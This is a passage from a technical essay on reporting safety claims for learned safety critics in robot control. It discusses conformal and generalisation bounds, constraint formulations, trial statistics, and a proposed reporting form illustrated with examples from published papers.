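The bound assumes that an engineer fixes the threshold before drawing the samples. Each threshold has a probability of at most β of giving a false bound, so if the engineer tries 1,000 thresholds and keeps the best, the probability of a false bound is at most 1,000β. This is still negligible with β = 10⁻¹⁶, but with β = 5% the limit exceeds 100% and no guarantee remains.

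### A probability bound when the dynamics are unknown

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) certify a policy for a system with unknown and possibly random dynamics, using a learned dynamics model instead of a reachability critic. After training, they record 1,000 trajectories and measure how far the model's predictions are from the true states. They choose an error band for each time step so that a new trajectory stays within all the bands with at least 90% probability.

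Next, they run the model from 2,000 new starting states. A start passes if every state inside the bands is safe for K steps. If v is the share of starts that pass, their theorem gives the lower bound

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

on the probability that the system stays safe. With their settings of N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound cannot exceed 83%, even if every start passes. When the paper says that its policy is safe "with high probability" for at least 50 steps in a pole-balancing task, the certified probability can therefore be no higher than 83%. The 50 steps last 2.5 seconds.

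The formula combines two kinds of probability that should stay separate. The number α is the chance that a trajectory leaves the error bands, so it affects how often the system is safe. The number δ is the chance that the sample of starting states was misleading, in which case the inequality may be false. Multiplying by 1 − δ lowers the bound but does not remove the chance of a misleading sample.

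The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds from every fixed start, whereas conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starts. Predictions that were always right from 90% of starts and always wrong from the rest would still meet that guarantee. An engineer can avoid this assumption by adding the two risks, because a run can become unsafe only if its start did not pass or its trajectory leaves the bands. If all 2,000 starts pass, the probability of safety is at least 1 − 0.03 − 0.10 = 87%, with 95% confidence in the sampling of the starts. The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, and with about 1,000 calibration trajectories it typically varies by around one percentage point.

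This certificate supports a probability claim over K steps only if the starting states in use come from the same distribution as those in the check. In one of the drone tasks, every start lies in a square with sides of 0.5 and has zero velocity, so the bound does not apply to a drone that is already moving at the start. Any change to the policy or the physical system also requires new calibration. The largest test used 72 observed variables. Ma and colleagues assume that the controller observes the full state, which they list as an open problem.

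Safety results alone can be uninformative. In the drone tasks, the policy from RESPO (the method that learns a violation probability) also achieved strong bounds over long horizons, but it did so by keeping the drone almost still.

### Bounds for environments a robot has not seen

A robot trained in one set of rooms may later work in different ones. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) addresses this problem with a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the average failure rate in new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones.

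A simple version shows what such a bound must account for. Suppose engineers test m policies in the same N independently drawn environments and keep the best one. With confidence 1 − β, its failure rate in new environments is at most

observed failure rate + √(ln(m/β) / (2N)).

With N = 1,000 and β = 1%, the extra term is 4.8 percentage points for a single policy chosen in advance. For the best of 1,000 policies, it rises to 7.6 points, because one of them may have done well in the test environments by luck. A neural network has too many possible settings to count in this way, so more advanced bounds depend on how much the training data influenced the choice of policy.

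This type of bound can be read as a probability averaged over environments. As with the icy floors, a failure rate of 5% could mean that the robot always fails in one room out of twenty. The bound would not apply if the robot trained in offices and then worked in a warehouse, unless the distribution also included warehouses.

### Certificates for larger systems

Solver-based proofs work only on small systems, while learned critics control robots with dozens of state variables. People often object to certificates in general for this reason, but the limits depend on the type of claim.

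| Certificate | Claim it supports | Largest system in the tests | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Every state in a box, without disturbances | 2 state variables | A search of the entire box |
| Lipschitz constants or cone programs | Worst case within a disturbance bound, for a small ball | 12 state variables | About a tenth of a second or less per ball |
| Scenario or split conformal bound | Share of unsafe states, without disturbances | 9 state variables | 3.7 million simulated runs in one test |
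| Conformal bound with a learned model | Probability of safety over K steps | 72 observed variables | 1,000 trajectories and 2,000 model checks |

The number of runs a scenario check needs does not depend on the number of state variables. For ε = 0.01% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, about 368,000 runs without a failure are enough. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) use the conformal version on learned sets for larger systems, including a quadrotor with 13 variables and a publisher–subscriber system with 40. They report better safety assurances than with existing methods. They train with approximate solutions from a planner that simulates many control sequences and keeps the best. Like Lin and Bansal, they assume known dynamics without disturbances.

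More simulation does not help if the learned set is poor. The rocket with no-go zones had only six variables, but no part of its learned set reached the required safety level before the correction, while the nine-variable car system passed with a large volume. The number of variables therefore does not reliably predict whether a certificate is possible.

The computing time for the worst-case check depends on how many states need a certificate. The time to check one ball grows only polynomially with the number of variables. But covering a 12-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 would take about 10¹⁵ balls of radius 0.1 on a regular grid, which is too many to check. A drone in flight needs a certificate only for the ball around its current state. If the next check fails, the drone can continue with the actions from the last successful check, because they lead all the way to the target, as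 in the simulated look-ahead filter of Hsu and colleagues.

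## How to report a safety claim for a learned critic

Papers on learned safety critics use words such as "guarantee", "safe set" and "probability" for results with very different support. The table compares eleven published cases. The wording column quotes a short phrase from each paper's title, abstract or text. Several of the papers state conditions for the quoted phrase elsewhere.

| Case | Trained quantity | Dynamics assumed | Evidence | Wording | Reading supported |
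|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Discounted lowest margin | Deterministic | Comparison with known solutions | "approximate the safe set" | All three, for an exact solution as γ tends to 1 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Discounted reach-avoid value | Deterministic | Proof for exact values; simulated check of the policy | "zero-violation guarantees" | Worst case without disturbances, if the simulator is accurate |
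| Srinivasan and colleagues (SQRL) | Discounted failure score | Random | Three simulated tasks | "true probability" | None for the score; fewer failures in the tests |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Discounted failure score, raised on purpose | Random | Very loose bound; five simulated tasks | "provably upper bound the likelihood of catastrophic failures" | None for the score; fewer failures in the tests |
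| Yu and colleagues (RCRL) | Discounted lowest margin | Deterministic | Convergence proof; few test flights | "the largest feasible set can be guaranteed" | Worst case without disturbances, in the limit that the proof covers |
| Ganai and colleagues (RESPO) | Discounted cost and violation score | Random | Proof for a cost of exactly zero; six benchmarks | "persistent safety" | Worst case, only where the exact cost is zero |
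| Fontanari and colleagues | Undiscounted probability of success | Random | 4,000 simulated runs from each of 1,000 states | "interpretable probabilities" | Probability, for one policy and noise level |
| *Agile But Safe* | Discounted reach-avoid value of one policy | Deterministic in the proof | 10,000 simulated episodes; 30 physical runs | "collision-free" | Probability, for the tested layouts |
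| Pandya and colleagues (ReGuard) | Discounted lowest margin | Deterministic in two of three tasks | Simulated tasks | "reliably steer LLM agents clear of catastrophic outcomes" | Probability, for the tested simulators |
| Solanki and colleagues | Discounted reward for reaching a target | Deterministic | Solver's bound on the equation error | "provably correct inner and outer" enclosures | Reachability within a box, after a further check at its boundary |
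| Li, Lee and colleagues | Reach-avoid value trained against an opponent | Bounded disturbance | Separate check of each small ball of states | "certifiable" | Worst case, for each certified ball |

These cases illustrate different kinds of claim. They are not a random sample of the literature, so they do not show how often papers misreport safety.

### Four recurring errors

Abstracts often omit conditions that appear in the body of the paper. Hsu and colleagues need an accurate simulator and Yu and colleagues need deterministic dynamics, but neither abstract mentions this. Stating a condition takes little space. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) describes the safety constraint in its training method as "hard at the level of the formulation", and explains in the next sentence that the critics learn from data, so it tests the trained policy's safety empirically.

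SQRL is the clearest case of a discounted score presented as a probability. Fontanari and colleagues call the same score a "pseudo-probability" and explain why a designer might want the discount. If a system runs forever with some risk at every step, its probability of eventual failure may be 1 in most states, so that probability cannot distinguish between them. Their critic avoids this problem by ending a run when the system reaches its target.

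A paper can also restate a result for deterministic systems as if it applied to random ones. Rao and colleagues credit the 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues with a "time-discounted robust Bellman equation under stochastic dynamics". Their formula has an adversarial disturbance and a sum over random next states, but the 2019 method is deterministic. The attribution appears in a background section and does not affect Rao and colleagues' own proofs, but a reader who looks up the equation there could conclude that the original result covers random systems.

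A test rate means little without the test conditions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the laboratory was reorganised, the policy failed all 8 runs from the same starting arrangements. Conditions can also differ between laboratories. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that teams testing GPT-6 Astra on one robot benchmark gave the model different sources of task knowledge and allowed it different numbers of actions.

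### Safety levels and what they leave open

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety constraints into three levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| III | Every constraint holds at every time step |
| II | Each constraint holds at each time step with at least a stated probability |
| I | The method encourages safety, for example by penalising violations or limiting their expected total cost |

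In this scheme, a limit on expected cost belongs to level I, even if the paper calls it a safety constraint. RESPO's cost constraint is therefore at level I unless the expected cost is exactly zero. A margin critic trained on random transitions is also at level I, because its average does not bound the probability of failure.

Level II does not specify a time horizon because its probability applies to single time steps. The risk accumulates over a run, so a system reported only as "level II, 99%" could fail in most runs of 100 steps. The levels also classify the constraint a method aims to satisfy, which the trained policy may not meet.

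### Which constraints imply which

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. In the table, a cost is a number from 0 to 1 that the system incurs at each step.

| Constraint | What it limits | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average discounted cost of a run | Special case of the expected cost per step |
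| Expected unsafe steps | The average discounted number of steps in unsafe states | Special case of the expected total cost |
| Joint chance constraint | The probability of entering an unsafe state at any time in the run | Follows from a limit on expected unsafe steps, without a discount |
| Expected cost per step | The average cost at each step | Covers the expected total cost and expected unsafe steps |
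| Almost-sure total cost | The discounted cost of a run, with probability 1 | Special case of the almost-sure cost with varying limits |
| Almost-sure cost, fixed limit | The cost at each step, with probability 1 | Special case of the almost-sure cost with varying limits |
| Almost-sure cost, varying limits | The cost at each step, with probability 1 | Covers the other two almost-sure constraints |

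The joint chance constraint matches a safety critic whose output is interpreted as a probability. Applying the same numerical limit to the expected number of unsafe steps guarantees that constraint only if the steps are not discounted, as with the humanoid that Mestres and colleagues trained.

A limit on expected unsafe steps also limits the probability of failure, but a limit on the probability of failure doesn't limit expected unsafe steps to the same value. If 2% of runs each spend 50 steps in an unsafe state and the rest spend none, the average number of unsafe steps per run is 1. The policy meets a 2% limit on the probability of failure but far exceeds a limit of 0.02 on expected unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues call replacing the probability limit with the expected-steps limit a conservative approximation, because it never accepts an unacceptable policy but may reject acceptable ones.

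The table's relation between per-step limits and a limit on the total holds only if the per-step limits can depend on the policy's earlier costs. Wachi and colleagues show that per-step limits can represent a total limit by setting each step's limit to what remains of the total limit. Limits fixed in advance can't always do this. Suppose a run has two steps and a total limit of 1, without discounting. One policy has costs of 1 and then 0, and another has costs of 0 and then 1. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow a policy with a cost of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2.

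Wachi and colleagues also record in their table which methods have a proof of safety during training and which have one only after convergence. They list no theoretical safety guarantee for the method by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, who claim a provable bound in their abstract. They list the method by Thomas and colleagues as having a guarantee of safety after convergence, but the table has no column for the deterministic dynamics that the proof requires. Readers can therefore learn from the table when a guarantee is supposed to apply, but not which systems it covers.

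### Current guidance on robot tests

Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to define success before a test begins. They recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup back on the table and tip it over. Two of them counted the run as a failure and a third counted it as a success. A safety test also needs a clear definition, because a light touch on an obstacle may or may not count as a collision. They also recommend reporting the number of runs under each condition, when the tests took place, the starting conditions and how those conditions compare with the ones in training.

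Percentages cannot replace the counts, because they don't show how many runs were done. In one test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared a policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 runs with another that succeeded in 11 of 17. They calculate an 11% probability that the second policy is actually better. With ten times as many runs and almost the same percentages, the first policy is clearly better.

Comparisons often need more runs than researchers do. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the 5% significance level and with 80% power. The same calculation gives about 435 trials per policy for collision rates of 5% and 10%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute ran 50 physical trials for each combination of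 task, policy and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes the team's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". It also notes that RoboArena, an evaluation with thousands of runs at seven institutions, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

A large number of trials may still contain few independent observations. In the factory benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot performs several jobs in one continuous run, and each job starts from the state the previous one left. The paper therefore recommends treating whole runs as the statistical unit, or accounting for the dependence between jobs. The Toyota team similarly notes that its uncertainty estimates describe individual trained networks and do not cover the variation from retraining.

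Excluding trials can also change a result. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), 5 of 200 simulated scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. Without an exclusion rule, a policy that did nothing would have succeeded in 2.5% of scenes. The paper states the rule, removes the same five scenes for every policy, and reports successes out of 195.

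### A proposed reporting form

The form below is an original proposal that combines these recommendations with the distinctions specific to safety critics. Nobody has tested whether it improves published claims. The right-hand column contains example entries for the simulated Hopper that Fontanari and colleagues tested with a safety filter at the training noise level.

| Field | What to state | Example: filtered Hopper |
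|---|---|---|
| Reading | Worst-case margin, probability of safety or expected margin | Probability of reaching the goal without falling |
| Trained equation and discount | The quantity an exact solution would give, and the final γ | Probability of success, no discount |
| Disturbances | A set for a worst-case reading, a distribution for the other two | Random velocity changes of up to 0.15 m/s |
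| Policy covered | The policy that the critic evaluates and the policy in the tests | Critic: backup policy. Tests: nominal and backup policies combined by the filter |
| Starting states and horizon | Where runs start and when they end | Estimated success above 99%; 6 metres or a fall |
| Evidence | Proof, certificate or trials, and what it applies to | Trials of the filtered robot |
| Counts and interval | Failures, runs, independent units and exclusions | About 31 failures in 1,100 runs; 11 seeds; success rate 94.4% to 100%, with seeds as units |
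| Place of testing | Simulator or physical site, and how it differs from the place of use | Simulation only |
| Known critic error | False approvals and false rejections against an independent check | Tested on either side of the 99% threshold; calibration elsewhere unknown |

The policy entry has two parts because the critic and the trials concern different controllers. If a paper reports the best of several trained networks, this entry should also state how many were trained and how the best one was chosen.

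A proof about an exact solution and a test of the trained network need separate entries under evidence. For RCRL, the convergence theorem would be one entry and the 20 test flights another.

A low training error is not enough for the last field. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) explains that a network can satisfy the reachability equation almost everywhere and still be too optimistic. The error can come from the few states where the value's slope changes abruptly. An independent check, such as simulating the policy from many states, can find errors that the training loss does not show.

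The rate of false approvals also needs a stated denominator. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 states, the critic approves 100 of them, and 20 of those are unsafe. The false approvals make up 2% of all tested states but 20% of the approved ones. The second figure is the relevant one for a robot that starts only in approved states.

An engineer who does not know a value should write "unknown" instead of leaving the entry out. The published claim must then be weak enough to be true whatever that value is.

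### "The learned set guarantees safety"

A guarantee can be short if the evidence supports it. For the moving point that Li, Lee and colleagues used as an example, one such claim would be:

> If the point starts anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, it reaches the target without failure when pulled towards it as strongly as possible for 46 steps, under any disturbance of at most 0.5 in either direction.

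The safety claim covers the starting states, the controller, the horizon and the disturbances. The Lipschitz check supports the claim if the equation of motion is correct.

Without a certificate, the claim has to be weaker. An engineer who drew 1,000 states at random from the learned set and simulated one run from each could write "the policy failed in 3 of 1,000 simulated runs from this set". That describes the average over the set, so some states could still be very dangerous. If nobody simulated the policy, the engineer can write "the critic scores these states above its safety threshold". This is true by definition, but it gives no assurance that the system is safe.

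A theorem about exact solutions supports only a conditional safety claim. For a margin critic in a deterministic system without disturbances, one could write "an exact solution would identify the safe set as γ tends to 1, but the trained network's error is unknown". The same sentence would be false for a system with random transitions.

### "The failure probability is 2%"

This number could come from test runs or directly from a critic, and the two cases need different sentences.

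| What is known | Sentence that remains true |
|---|---|
| 2 failures in 100 independent runs under stated conditions | "Two of 100 runs failed under these conditions (95% interval for the failure probability: 0.6% to 7.0%)." |
| A rounded failure rate, but not the number of runs | "About 2% of test runs failed; the number of runs is unknown." |
| A discounted failure score with γ = 0.99, for episodes of at most 200 steps | "The score is 0.02. If it is exact, the policy it evaluates fails in 2% to 15% of episodes." |
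| A failure score whose discount is unknown | "The critic's failure score is 0.02." |

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the Wilson formula used for the interval in the first row. A rounded rate of 2% could mean one failure in 41 runs, with an interval from 0.4% to 12.6%, or 200 failures in 10,000 runs, with an interval from 1.7% to 2.3%. Readers need the count to distinguish these cases.

The upper end of the range in the third row is the score divided by γ²⁰⁰, the same conversion as for SQRL's score. If episodes could last 500 steps, the upper end would exceed 100%.

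Even a well-estimated failure rate should be reported with the starting states and places it covers, because an average may not apply to any particular floor, as in the icy floors example.

### "No collisions in 50 trials"

If the 50 trials were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the collision probability runs from 0 to 7.1%. The claim could become:

> The robot completed 50 independent runs without a collision in one corridor, with fixed obstacles and a new starting position for each run. Its collision probability under these conditions may be as high as 7.1%, at 95% confidence.

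The upper limit for the same result was 5.8% in earlier examples because they used a one-sided limit, while the Wilson interval here is two-sided. A report should name its method so that readers do not mistake a difference in method for a difference between robots.

The interval changes if the trials depend on one another. Suppose the robot made 50 deliveries in five continuous runs of ten, and obstacles it moved during one delivery stayed where it left them for the next. Only the five runs are independent. With no collisions in five runs, the probability that a run contains a collision could be as high as 43%. If the report does not explain how the trials relate, it can claim only that the robot made 50 deliveries without a collision, with no interval.

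Exclusions matter even more when the reported failure count is zero. If Li, Lee and colleagues left three crashes out of their record of 50 successful drone flights, the interval for the crash rate over all 53 flights would be 1.9% to 15.4%.

Where the critic was tested also limits the claim. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as an average over a stated distribution of real environments and assumes that the test environments are independent draws from it. Fifty runs in one corridor count as one draw from a distribution of buildings, so they do not support an interval for other buildings.

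### Objections to the form

Specialists may reply that every guarantee is conditional and that their colleagues know this. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation. A paper does not have to repeat its assumptions in every sentence, and one clear statement in the abstract may be enough.

But a reader can know that conditions exist without knowing which ones apply. Specialists have published conflicting descriptions of the same work. Rao and colleagues attribute an equation for random dynamics to a paper that Ganai and colleagues classify as deterministic in their survey. Bharadhwaj and colleagues claim a provable bound on failures for their method, but Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for it. An engineer who wants to use either method would have to read the proofs to find out what they cover.

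Another worry is that authors will fill in a form mechanically. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS already requires a checklist, which *Lift, See, Act* (2026) reproduces. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify each answer in one or two sentences. The organisers reject papers without the checklist before review, but reviewers have to catch inaccurate answers. Reviewers are asked to use the answers as one factor in their assessment.

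The safety form is less vulnerable to this because it requires values. An entry such as "γ = 0.7, with episodes of up to 500 steps" shows readers that the score cannot approximate the probability of failure over an episode, which "Yes, we report the discount" would not. Entries marked unknown are also informative. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applied its own checklist to a published robot model and found success rates, but no figures for adaptation trials, resets or robot time. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) recommends that authors complete such checklists as a self-audit and that reviewers receive short prompts based on them. No form can prevent false entries, but releasing the record of each run would let others recalculate the counts.

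The strongest practical objection is that researchers should train critics on the right quantity instead of describing the wrong one more carefully, and in several cases they can. El-Hajj and colleagues changed the discounted equation so that its exact solution has the correct sign for any discount. Fontanari and colleagues removed the discount and trained on success probability directly.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, changed how the equation treats randomness. They count units of damage and ask how many a system must be able to absorb. For an action a in state s, the smallest sufficient budget k satisfies

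k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of { d + minₐ′ k(s′, a′) },

where d is 1 if damage can occur on the way to s′ and 0 otherwise. The maximum replaces the average over next states. In the earlier example of a drone that the wind may blow into a wall, count the crash as one unit of damage that ends the run. The budget is then 1 in both the yard and the corridor, so neither is safe for a drone that must never crash. The margin critic, in contrast, gave both places positive values.

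This supports a worst-case reading, but the learner must know which next states are possible. A gust that occurs once in a million transitions will probably not appear in 10,000 samples, and a learner that relies only on those samples will then miss it. Castellano and colleagues therefore require an approximate model of the transitions and calculate how many samples it takes to build one. Their method covers finitely many states and actions. The equation has several solutions, since adding 1 to every budget gives another. Their algorithm finds the right one by starting from zero.

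Changing the quantity may also require a different kind of policy. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) studies how to reach a target with the highest probability while keeping the probability of failure below a limit. In one of its examples, the best policy uses the elapsed time and almost always reaches the target, while policies that depend only on the current state almost never do. If an engineer trained a critic on the correct probability for one of these state-only policies, the estimate would be accurate but the policy would still be poor.

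A claim about the filtered robot has to include the noise level, the starting states and the policies that were in control, even with Fontanari and colleagues' undiscounted critic, which is trained on the right quantity.
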